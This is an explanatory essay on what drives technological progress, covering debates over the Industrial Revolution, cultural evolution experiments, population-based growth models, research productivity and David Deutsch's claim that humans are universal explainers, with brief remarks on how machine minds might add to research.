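Works in Progress' *What makes Joel Mokyr great* notes that most of the public, and even many historians, attribute modern growth to material causes such as coal, conquest and colonialism rather than ideas.

The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), explains the inventions by prices. Labour was expensive in eighteenth-century Britain and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour or burned a lot of coal could pay there and lose money elsewhere. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine that let one person spin many threads at once, earned a return of about 38 per cent a year in England and 2.5 per cent in France, and made a loss in India. If he is right, the French had no reason to want the machine, and more intelligence or a better Enlightenment would not have given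 them one. Once British engineers had made steam engines that burned less coal, the engines were worth buying where coal was expensive, and the technology spread.

Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that England and the Yangzi Delta, the region around Shanghai, were about equally prosperous until the second half of the eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land for food, fuel and fibre. England escaped this shortage because it had coal in convenient places and could import cotton and sugar from the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of these crops. Pomeranz estimates that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken over 23 million acres of sheep pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland. China had plenty of coal too, but most of it was far from the delta.

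The best evidence for choosing between these accounts comes from comparing places that shared some of the supposed causes but lacked others. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda's *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023) does this for the 41 counties of England. Textile industry developed in counties that started with low wages and plenty of mechanical skill, and being close to coal made little difference. The findings on wages and coal count against Allen's theory, at least within England. Literacy also made little difference, so the results favour practical skills, such as cutting an accurate gear, over book learning. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider have also found that hand spinners earned much less than Allen assumed, so the spinning jenny would have saved less in wages.

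As for Pomeranz, later estimates of Chinese income by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues suggest that even the Yangzi Delta had fallen behind before the middle of the eighteenth century. If so, the gap opened before American cotton could have caused it, though the Chinese figures are rough. Colonies look like the weaker half of his explanation in any case. Spain and Portugal had large empires for centuries without industrialising. Belgium, which had coal but no colonies, was among the first countries to follow Britain.

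Prices and resources explain why industry began in Britain better than they explain why growth has continued. Switzerland had neither colonies nor much coal, and it also grew rich. Mokyr points out in his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), that gains from trade, better institutions and capital accumulation run into diminishing returns. A country can open a trade route or abolish a bad law only once. Whether technological progress also runs into diminishing returns is, he says, more controversial. Two centuries of growth suggest that new knowledge has so far contributed more than cheap coal could have. Allen and Pomeranz may therefore be right about why industry began in Britain, even if Mokyr is right about what has sustained growth since.

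### Does technology need explanation at all?

Mokyr and Deutsch both assume that progress depends on people knowing why things work. Some anthropologists think traditional societies produced excellent technology without this knowledge. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, argues this in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, using the example of cassava, a starchy root. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints the passage.

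Bitter varieties of cassava grow well in poor soil, partly because they contain chemicals that release cyanide and keep insects away. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. Women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Boiling the roots alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but it would leave enough cyanide to cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis years later.

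Henrich imagines a mother who questions the procedure. She guesses that its purpose is to remove the bitterness, finds by experiment that she can do this with much less work, and uses the saved time to look after her children. Years later the whole family falls ill, and nobody connects the illness with the cooking. She would have done better to copy her elders without thinking. Henrich concludes that natural selection favoured people who often trusted tradition over their own judgment.

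Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans need so much faith. The early steps are the hard work, and their benefit is obvious because they remove the bitterness and the immediate danger. The last step is mostly waiting. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich used, told Mercier and Morin that people prefer the bread after the wait, which gives it a sourdough taste and a better texture. They concede that the Tukanoans may like the taste only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

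Even if people keep the last step because of the taste, they don't necessarily know about the cyanide, and they would still be protecting their health by accident. So the objection weakens the claim that people copy blindly more than it weakens the claim that useful techniques can survive even when their users can't explain why they work.

Bows offer similar evidence. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, a hunting people in Tanzania, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021). They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the bow. The makers understood only some of the trade-offs in a bow's design, and older makers understood no more than younger ones. Some of their choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Even so, the Hadza get most of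 their meat by hunting with these bows.

### The wheel experiment

Interviews can't show how a technology improved in the past, but in an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues watched one improve. Students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as quickly as possible. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a weight that could go in any of twelve positions, giving 20,736 (12⁴) possible arrangements. The wheel was easier to spin with the weights close to the axle, but it got a better start with a higher centre of mass, which required moving a weight outwards. The fastest wheels balanced these two effects.

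Each chain had five students, and each student had five tries. Every student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. In the first fourteen chains, average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5.

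In another fourteen chains, students could also write down a theory for the next person. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and their understanding hardly changed. Only six of the 56 inherited theories covered both factors that affected speed. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other. Inheriting a partial theory seems to have narrowed what they tried.

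The main dispute is over the test of understanding. A rival team in Lyon noticed that "no difference" was one of the test's three possible answers but was never correct, as a team member recounts in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*. Students who assumed that each answer was correct equally often would have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding did improve along with speed.

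Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. They marked the written theories on a scale from 0 to 4. Over the first four participants in a chain, marks rose by about 0.4 per participant, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. But scores on the ten pairs had no clear relation to theory marks or wheel speed. They conclude that the original test was flawed, because the students practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

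Before the Lyon side's replication came out, Derex and Boyd replied to an earlier article from that side in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*. They say they never claimed that reasoning plays no part, only that technology can improve without an improvement in understanding. Their 2015 paper, *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, had found that reasoning was important for producing innovations. They also object that laboratory puzzles are too easy to be good evidence about real technology. Someone who could invent a kayak alone would still need warm clothes and a harpoon to survive in the Arctic, and nobody has time to invent them all. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, still cite the wheel as evidence that improvement doesn't require accurate understanding.

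The criticisms suggest that the students in Lille did learn something. They don't show that understanding made the wheels faster, since people who have seen faster wheels will naturally write better theories about them. Comparing the Lille chains with and without written theories tests the cause more directly, and the theories made no detectable difference to speed. But most of those theories were poor, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a good one would do.

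A larger limitation is that the students in Lille could only move four weights. They couldn't, for example, have replaced the wheel with a sledge. Högberg and colleagues point out that the experiment couldn't test invention because it gave the students no opportunity to invent. The result fits the history of steam quite well, because the Cornish engineers also improved a design by copying what worked. But it isn't evidence that people could have reached the diesel engine or the vaccine in the same way.

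Deutsch's claim about *Homo erectus* is open to challenge. Intricate tools may be too complicated to come from genes alone, but they could have come from many generations of copying and small changes, without anyone having a good explanation of the whole. Deutsch can answer that copying already takes creativity, since the learner has to guess what the teacher is doing. He can accept the cassava case too, because he says static societies preserve some useful truths in taboos that nobody understands. But Henrich thinks the mother's society is wise to discourage her from asking questions, while Deutsch would say that a society that does this will never find out about the cyanide in cassava.

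### Adding minds and changing nothing else

Suppose the number of capable adults in a European country in 1700 had doubled overnight, while its land, schools, tools and beliefs stayed the same.

On Henrich's account, the newcomers would be useful even if none of them understood anything new. More people would make small changes, and others would copy the successful ones, so ordinary techniques should improve somewhat faster. How much faster depends on how well people exchange ideas, which is the subject of theories about the "collective brain".

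Deutsch would expect very little progress if the country was static and the newcomers had grown up in it, because they would have learned not to question things. But adults who had grown up elsewhere would still have their creativity, and the society would have to rely on punishing dissent, which Deutsch thinks works badly. In a country with a tradition of criticism, the newcomers would help, as more people always do.

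For Mokyr, it matters what the newcomers know and whom they talk to. Thousands of extra craftsmen might only reach the existing dead ends sooner. Extra scientists could widen the epistemic base, but their discoveries would do little for industry unless craftsmen heard about and could use them.

If Allen's theory is right, doubling the number of workers might even slow invention, because lower wages would give employers less reason to buy spinning machines. Pomeranz's account implies a worse outcome, because the extra people would need food, fuel and clothing from land that was already running short.

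The predictions change if the extra minds are machines and the year is 2026. Deutsch and Mokyr have much less reason to expect waste now that science and industry are organised to use new ideas. If the machines do research themselves and make invention cheaper, Allen's reasoning doesn't imply a slowdown either. It implies inventors would look for ways to save on whatever was still expensive, such as laboratory work. Machines don't need farmland, but they do need electricity and computer chips, so a shortage like the one Pomeranz describes could still limit their number.

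## Do more minds bring faster progress?

If extra people would have helped a European country in 1700, larger populations should generally have invented more than smaller ones. Economists have a theory of why they would, and some figures from prehistory fit it. The twentieth century is harder to explain, because the number of researchers rose enormously while growth stayed much the same.

### One inventor, many users

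Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, made non-rival ideas central to the theory of growth. A factory illustrates the argument of his 1990 paper, *Endogenous Technological Change*. An owner who wants to double output can build a second, identical factory. This takes twice as much land and twice as many machines and workers, but both factories can use the same blueprints. Doubling everything except the ideas is therefore enough to double output, and improving the ideas as well will more than double it.

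Firms pay for research because patents and secrecy let them charge for the results. But they can't stop other inventors from studying a new product, so in Romer's model each idea also helps people find later ones.

Inventing something takes the same effort however many people will use it, so having more people could speed up progress. If one person in a thousand has a useful idea each year, a valley of 1,000 people gets one new idea a year, and a country of a million equally clever people gets 1,000. If news travels freely, everyone in the country can use all of them.

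### A million years of population growth

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) built this reasoning into a model of almost all of human history. Everyone in the model has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology raises the population, as it mostly did before 1800. If landowners' share of output is about a third, which Kremer considers a high estimate, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

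Together, these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate should be proportional to its size, so a world with twice as many people should have twice the growth rate. Such growth is much faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. The table uses the estimates in Kremer's paper.

| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
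| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% | 158,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 1,240 years |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 120 years |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 38 years |

The pattern holds roughly until the 1960s. After that, population growth slowed even though the population was larger than ever, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes, since richer people tend to have fewer children. There were also long interruptions earlier, such as the period between 1200 and 1400, when the world's population did not grow overall after the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

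Kremer's population figure for 300,000 BC is not based on a census, and the economic historian Timothy Guinnane has argued that many of the more recent figures in Kremer's main source are little better than guesses. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, but those aren't based on prehistoric censuses either. Still, population growth was certainly far slower before farming than in 1900, so better figures would probably still show the overall acceleration.

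The explanation for the acceleration is more doubtful. Farming, writing and printing might each have sped up progress for reasons unrelated to population growth, while population happened to be rising. Kremer accepts that a series of particular events could produce the same figures, but sees no reason to prefer that explanation to a simple theory that already fits them.

China is an obvious difficulty for the theory, because it had many times Britain's population when the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Kremer answers that ideas cross borders, so a country can use the inventions of everyone it is in contact with. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but it could use technology from at least as many inventors and had the education and institutions to do so. Kremer also allows for poverty making each person less inventive. These answers are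 reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test by comparing modern countries.

### When the seas rose

A better test would compare places that couldn't exchange ideas. Around 10,000 BC, as the ice sheets melted, rising seas flooded the land bridges and left several populations almost completely isolated from one another. Kremer compares these populations as they were in about 1500, soon after Columbus reached the Americas.

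The Old World had the most land, the most people (about 407 million) and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with about 14 million people, farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia had around 200,000 hunter-gatherers. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, had between 1,200 and 5,000 people, who lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The people of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

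If technology were unrelated to initial population, there would be only a one in 24 chance that the four regions that still had people would rank in the same order by technology as by size. Including Flinders Island, the chance would be one in 120.

Those odds rest on the assumption that size was the only relevant difference between the regions. Jared Diamond later argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, and that its crops could spread east and west without a change of climate. A big continent is likely to have more useful species as well as more inventors, so the ranking fits both Kremer's theory and Diamond's, and we can't use it to tell which factor mattered.

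### The collective brain

Kremer's model assumes that ideas eventually reach everyone who could use them. Some anthropologists think population matters most through this spread of ideas. The collective brain hypothesis holds that inventiveness depends more on how many people exchange ideas, and how well they do so, than on individual ability. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* compares a society to a mind and says that innovations require a specific innovator "no more than our thoughts require a specific neuron". According to *Animal and human innovation*, Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich go further and argue that social learning has driven human inventiveness and even IQ.

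Henrich's model, from 2004, explains how a population could also lose technology. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most people do it a bit worse, but an occasional lucky or talented learner does it better and becomes the next person to copy. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is:

change in skill = s × (ln N + 0.58) − c

Skill grows if the population is large enough for its best learner to make up for everyone's mistakes. The number of people needed depends on how far the typical copy falls short of the original, relative to how much the copies vary. If the shortfall is five times the variation, about 83 people are enough to keep a skill going. If it is nine times the variation, it takes about 4,550. A population the size of Tasmania's would keep the skill that is easier to copy but might well lose the harder one.

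The Tasmanians do seem to have lost some technology. Archaeologists have found old bone tools on the island, but the islanders no longer made them when Europeans arrived. But Kremer notes that the Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, long after the sea had isolated them.

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the hypothesis by counting the kinds of fishing tools that ten island societies in Oceania used around the time of early contact with Europeans. Larger populations generally had more kinds. Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tool, so the returns to population diminished steeply, at least in fishing. Other factors mattered too, since the Trobriand Islands had more people than Yap but fewer than half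 as many kinds of tool.

Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found a similar relation among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Larger groups had more kinds of tools for getting food, and more complex ones. But among North American hunter-gatherers, according to *Tool use as adaptation*, the risk of running out of food seems to matter more than group size, perhaps because people who often face shortages need specialised tools. Hunters who move camp also have to carry everything they own, which limits how many tools they can keep, whatever the size of their group.

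Experimental results also conflict. In 2013, six years before their wheel experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues published a study in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people made arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Group members could learn from each other between attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had been taught, made improvements more often, and were more likely to retain both skills.

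*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* gave the opposite result with paper planes. Successive participants saw planes made by one, two or four predecessors before making their own. Those who saw more planes had better ones to learn from, but flight distances improved over the generations only when each person learned from a single predecessor. The extra examples may have been more than people could remember, and a larger group seems to be of little help to people who can't pick out its good ideas.

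Krist Vaesen and colleagues made the most thorough attack on the hypothesis in 2016. They argued that Henrich's model and a related one link population to technology only under implausible conditions, such as people seeking out the best expert to learn from. In traditional societies, people learn many skills from their parents instead. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) reports that Vaesen and colleagues also found no evidence that modern human behaviour first appeared while populations were growing. They thought the Tasmanian record contradicted the models too, because Tasmanians gave up simple bone tools but kept making stone tools, clothes and canoes, some of which were more complex.

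Henrich, Boyd, Derex and others replied that children may start by copying their parents but often improve their skills later by watching more skilled people. They also said that the relevant population is the people who exchange ideas, whose number may be very different from the number who share a language or territory. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* gives some support to this reply, because in its models the effective population can be much smaller than the headcount, for instance when many people learn from the same person.

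The distinction is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a large population has few tools, a defender can always say that its members weren't well connected. Testing that claim requires a separate measure of their connections, which is rarely possible for people who lived thousands of years ago. The evidence that larger groups have more technology is fairly good for farmers and weak for hunter-gatherers, and the Tasmanian case is too disputed to be strong evidence.

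### More researchers, the same growth

The effect of numbers should be much easier to see in modern research, since companies and governments keep records of what they spend on it. In Romer's original model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so if a country doubles that number and keeps it there, technology should improve twice as fast from then on.

American economic growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year for two centuries, although spending on research has risen greatly. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same pattern in individual products, firms and industries. The paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Doubling a chip's density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early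 1970s, so research productivity, measured as the percentage improvement per researcher, has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its old level.

In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy thinks the paper became famous more for showing that very different fields need more and more research to keep improving than for testing growth theory.

The usual objection is to measuring progress in percentages. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling the count meant adding 2,300, whereas doubling it on a chip with 100 billion means adding another 100 billion. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why proportional growth "should be the benchmark". But growth in living standards is normally described as a percentage, and Romer's model predicted percentage growth. The finding therefore counts against that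 model, even if "harder to find" is a misleading description of what happened to transistors.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues make a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth in productivity, or from a technical measure such as chip density, rather than counting ideas directly. But productivity growth could also be lower than expected because firms make less use of good ideas.

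Fort and colleagues therefore linked patents to records of all American private firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research fell among companies listed on the stock market, as older studies had found, but rose among all firms taken together. At the start of the period, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research typically went on to get about 2.6 per cent more patents. By 2016, that figure had risen to 4.8 per cent. Patents didn't seem to be getting more trivial either, because the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker became stronger. The part of this growth that patents didn't predict declined, possibly because firms have become better at keeping their ideas from rivals, so that each idea helps fewer firms.

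Patents cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be unpatented. Even their later figure shows diminishing returns within a firm, since 10 per cent more research brought far less than a 10 per cent increase in patents. Their results do make it doubtful that easy discoveries are simply running out, but research spending in their data still tripled while growth in output per worker stayed roughly flat.

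### An equation for progress

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had proposed a way to fix Romer's model in 1995. The equation that relates research effort and existing knowledge to technological progress is called the idea production function. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a version of Jones's in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, usually measured as total factor productivity.
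- S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for their skill.
- α (alpha) is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
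- β (beta) is how quickly further progress gets harder as technology improves. Economists call this "fishing out", because people catch the easy fish first.

Romer's model is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. S^λ pushes it up at λ times the growth rate of S, while A^(−β) pulls it down at β times the growth rate of A. The two have to cancel out:

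λ × growth of S = β × growth of A

growth of A = λ × growth of S ÷ β

MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ to be 0.75 and β to be 2.4, following Bloom and colleagues. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. Both values are uncertain, but researchers can estimate their ratio from past growth much more accurately than either value alone. If λ is 1, for example, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1, which gives almost the same rate of improvement, about 1.29 per cent a year.

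The formula includes the growth rate of the research workforce but not its size, so doubling the number of researchers once raises the level of technology without permanently speeding up its growth. With λ at 0.75, progress is at first about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.75), but the extra discoveries make the next ones harder, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. The level of technology ends up about 24 per cent higher than it would have been (2^(0.75÷2.4)). Doubling it would take about nine times as many researchers.

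The constant α has dropped out too, so permanently doubling every researcher's productivity would also improve technology only once, in this case by about a third.

These estimates may understate the returns to adding researchers of equal ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that Ekerdt and Wu attribute about half of the apparent stepping on toes to a decline in researchers' average ability. People with the most talent for research tend to enter it first, so the profession has to recruit less suited people as it grows.

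Kremer found no such diminishing returns in the very long run. When he fitted a version of Jones's equation to his population figures, total research output seemed to rise at least in proportion to population, though he warns that the estimate is imprecise. A plausible reason for the difference is that a larger population in 1000 BC meant towns, specialists and people to argue with. Adding a thousand engineers to a field that already has thousands probably brings fewer of those benefits.

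### If the number of researchers stops growing

*Draft for comment*, an essay on how non-economists have misread Bloom and colleagues, points out that falling research productivity doesn't by itself mean growth will end. In the equation, progress can continue at 1.25 per cent a year for ever, as long as research effort keeps growing by 4 per cent a year.

With human researchers alone, research effort probably can't keep growing at its past rate for ever. MacAskill and Moorhouse put world population growth at around 1 per cent a year and falling. Research effort has grown faster because a rising share of people do research, but that share can't exceed 100 per cent. If research effort eventually grew by 1 per cent a year, in line with population, technology would improve by only 0.31 per cent a year.

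If both stopped growing, progress would slow but never quite stop. Starting from 1.25 per cent a year, growth would halve in about 33 years and fall to about 0.3 per cent after a century. Technology would then be about 1.8 times its present level, compared with about 3.5 times if research effort had kept growing by 4 per cent a year. Jones originally suggested the reverse feedback, in which better technology let the population grow and the larger population kept technology improving (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). That feedback has weakened now that richer people have fewer children.

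The slowdown could be a long way off, because only about ten million people, or one in 800, are researchers. If their number grew by 4 per cent a year while the population grew by 1 per cent, their share would take nearly 80 years to reach one in 80. Many countries still give few of their talented children the chance of a research career. However, each extra researcher may contribute less than the last.

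Few of the world's eight billion people are researchers, so extra minds would add far more to research if they all worked in it. Five million more people, spread across occupations as people are now, would raise research effort by about 0.06 per cent and eventually improve technology by about 0.02 per cent. If all five million were researchers, they would raise research effort by half and eventually improve technology by about 13 per cent. But someone would first have to raise and train these researchers, and many of the people with the most talent for research are already doing it.

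## Can humans already understand anything that can be understood?

Adding more researchers with ordinary human abilities brings diminishing returns, but a mind that could understand things no person can would add something different. Deutsch thinks no such mind can exist, because people are already universal explainers. He draws on both the theory of computation and the philosopher Karl Popper's theory of knowledge.

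### Guessing and criticising

On a common account of science, people observe the same thing many times and conclude that it always happens, which philosophers call induction. For example, people conclude that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every morning so far. But no number of past sunrises logically implies another, and philosophers since David Hume in the eighteenth century have struggled to say what justifies the conclusion.

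Popper answered that everyone instead learns by guessing, and then looking for mistakes in their guesses through argument and experiment. For example, one black swan would refute the theory that all swans are white, even if people had already seen a thousand white ones. Observations help people choose between theories they have already thought of, and any theory that survives may still be wrong.

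In *The Reach of Explanations*, the first chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) recalls that before 2000 he had seen thousands of dates, all in years that began with 19. By simple induction, he would have expected the next year to begin with 19 too. He instead expected 20, and then no more 19s for 17,000 years, because he knew how calendars work.

A defender of induction can reply that this is a weak version of it. Someone who had watched a car's mileage counter roll over from 1999 to 2000 could have predicted the change from experience. Deutsch answers that people need a theory to work out which experiences count as repetitions. For example, they need one to know that a sunrise seen in a mirror isn't a second sunrise, or that the sun still rises on a cloudy morning. That seems right, though it leaves open how much of the theory a learner could pick up from enough experience.

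Popper's main rivals today are Bayesians, who think evidence makes theories more or less probable. Mindscape's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation* mentions Deutsch's recent work on a theorem that Popper and David Miller used against them. Suppose someone rolls a die, and the theory is that it shows a six. Learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. Popper and Miller split the theory into two claims. The evidence establishes the first, "six or even". They took the second, "six or odd", to be everything the theory adds to the evidence, and its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Whatever the theory, evidence can never raise the probability of this second claim, so they concluded that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. The arithmetic is correct, but "six or odd" is a strange way to describe what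 "six" adds to "even", and most Bayesians reject that description. Deutsch's claim about universal explainers could be true whether or not the argument works, since it requires only that people can create explanations.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch points out that myths can be testable, although Popper thought testability set science apart from them. In a Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, kidnaps Persephone, goddess of spring. He releases her under a marriage contract, with a magic seed that compels her to visit him every year. During each visit, her mother Demeter's sadness makes the earth cold. The myth implies that winter comes everywhere at once, so a Greek could have refuted it by visiting Australia in January, when it is summer there.

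But believers could easily have repaired the story. They could have said that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself and into the southern hemisphere. They could also have replaced the contract with an escape, or the whole cast with Freyr, a Norse god whose success in his war against the cold varies through the year. The myth's details can change freely because almost none of them are connected to the seasons, except the statement that winter comes once a year. Deutsch calls any explanation like this bad, whether or not it is testable.

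Seasons occur because the Earth's axis tilts by about 23.4 degrees. At 50 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Prague, the midday sun stands 63.4 degrees above the horizon in late June and 16.6 degrees in late December. Level ground therefore gets about three times as much midday sunlight in June, even before allowing for the atmosphere. The same tilt determines the length of the days, the position of the tropics and the reversal of the seasons in Australia. Deutsch calls such an explanation hard to vary, because changing the angle to fix one of these predictions would make the others wrong. In his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, he compares forecasting a trend without such an account of its cause to saying that "a wizard did it".

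Nobody has a way of measuring how hard an explanation is to vary, and even good explanations can be varied a little. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that there was another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they again supposed that there was an extra planet, but there wasn't one, and Einstein's new theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. Still, adding a planet is a better repair than having Demeter banish the warmth, because astronomers could work out where to look for the planet.

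### The argument for universality

Deutsch argues in several books and interviews that people can find explanations of this kind for everything that has one. Put together, his argument looks roughly like this:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A universal computer can simulate any physical object, as accurately as anyone likes.
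3. Every mind runs on a physical object, so a universal computer could run the same program as any mind.
4. A human brain is a universal computer, apart from its limited speed and memory, and people can extend both.
5. So humans, with tools and time, could run any program that any other mind could run.
6. Creating explanations is an all-or-nothing ability. A mind either can't do it or could, in principle, explain everything that has an explanation. Humans can do it.
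7. So no mind could grasp an explanation that humans, with tools and time, could not.

The claim about universal computers is very secure. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could imitate any other by reading a description of it, and no design since has computed anything that Turing's couldn't, though many are far faster. No computer can solve certain problems, such as telling for every possible program whether it will ever stop, but a machine mind couldn't solve them either. In *David Deutsch*, an episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked whether some interesting problems might be insoluble. Deutsch replied that even if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still name it and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, but they would still understand the law.

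The claim about simulating physical objects is a little less secure. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files III*, that he has proved it, assuming quantum theory is true. But he also told Patel that quantum theory is false, since he expects a better theory to replace it. A future theory might allow a machine to do things that no computer can simulate, but nobody has a good reason to expect that.

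Turing modelled his machine on a clerk with pencil and paper, so a person with enough paper can do whatever it does. Strictly speaking, a universal computer has unlimited memory, and commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, disagree about whether this rules people out. One says that no finite mind is truly universal, and another says that people can make more memory whenever they need it. The second answer seems good enough here, because real computers have finite memory too.

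### The cost of thinking

A person and a supercomputer are both universal, but universality doesn't determine how long a computation takes. Suppose an explanation depends on a calculation with 10¹⁸ simple steps. The fastest supercomputers could do it in about a second. A person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. All eight billion people, sharing the work perfectly, would need about four years.

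Deutsch accepts that some problems would take too long. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With n cities there are this many possible routes:

(n − 1)! ÷ 2

A computer that checked 10¹⁸ routes a second could find the shortest route through 25 cities in under four days by checking every route, but 30 cities would take it about 140,000 years. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points, because they had worked out how to rule out nearly all the routes without checking them. Their idea saved far more work than a faster computer could have, which supports Deutsch's emphasis on explanations over computing power, although coming up with good ideas also takes thinking time.

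In response to the problem of speed, Deutsch told Patel that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Patel doubted that this would be easy. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that a radically augmented human would be a different kind of intelligence, so Deutsch's reply doesn't show what humans can do as they are. Similarly, finishing a marathon in well under an hour on a motorbike wouldn't show that a runner could run that fast.

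No existing device lets a person think a thousand times faster, and a person using a fast computer still has to read the results at human speed. If people could match a machine mind only by adopting its hardware, the eight billion people alive today could not match it, because they lack that hardware. Whether a person upgraded with it would still be human may not matter much for the effects of AI.

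### Running a program and understanding it

Someone who did have 32 billion years could work through every step of an alien mind's program on paper and still have no idea what the alien was thinking. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a story about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without knowing any Chinese. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every operation of formal logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out the rules again if he had forgotten them.

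Being able to run any program is not enough to understand everything that can be understood. Deutsch himself thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made the right intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, an ape's brain is also close to being a universal computer, and no ape understands quantum theory because apes lack the right program. A machine might then have a program that lets it understand things we can't, just as our program lets us understand things apes can't.

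Deutsch doubts that anything could understand more than humans can, because some abilities have no higher level. His book gives the example of systems for writing numbers. Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers get bigger, but ten digits can represent every whole number if their value depends on their place, so no other system can represent more. He thinks the ability to explain is universal in the same way, and that humans reached that universality in a single jump.

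Two systems can both be universal even if one of them is useless for most purposes. Tally marks can represent every whole number too, but writing a million takes a million strokes, and long division would be hopeless.

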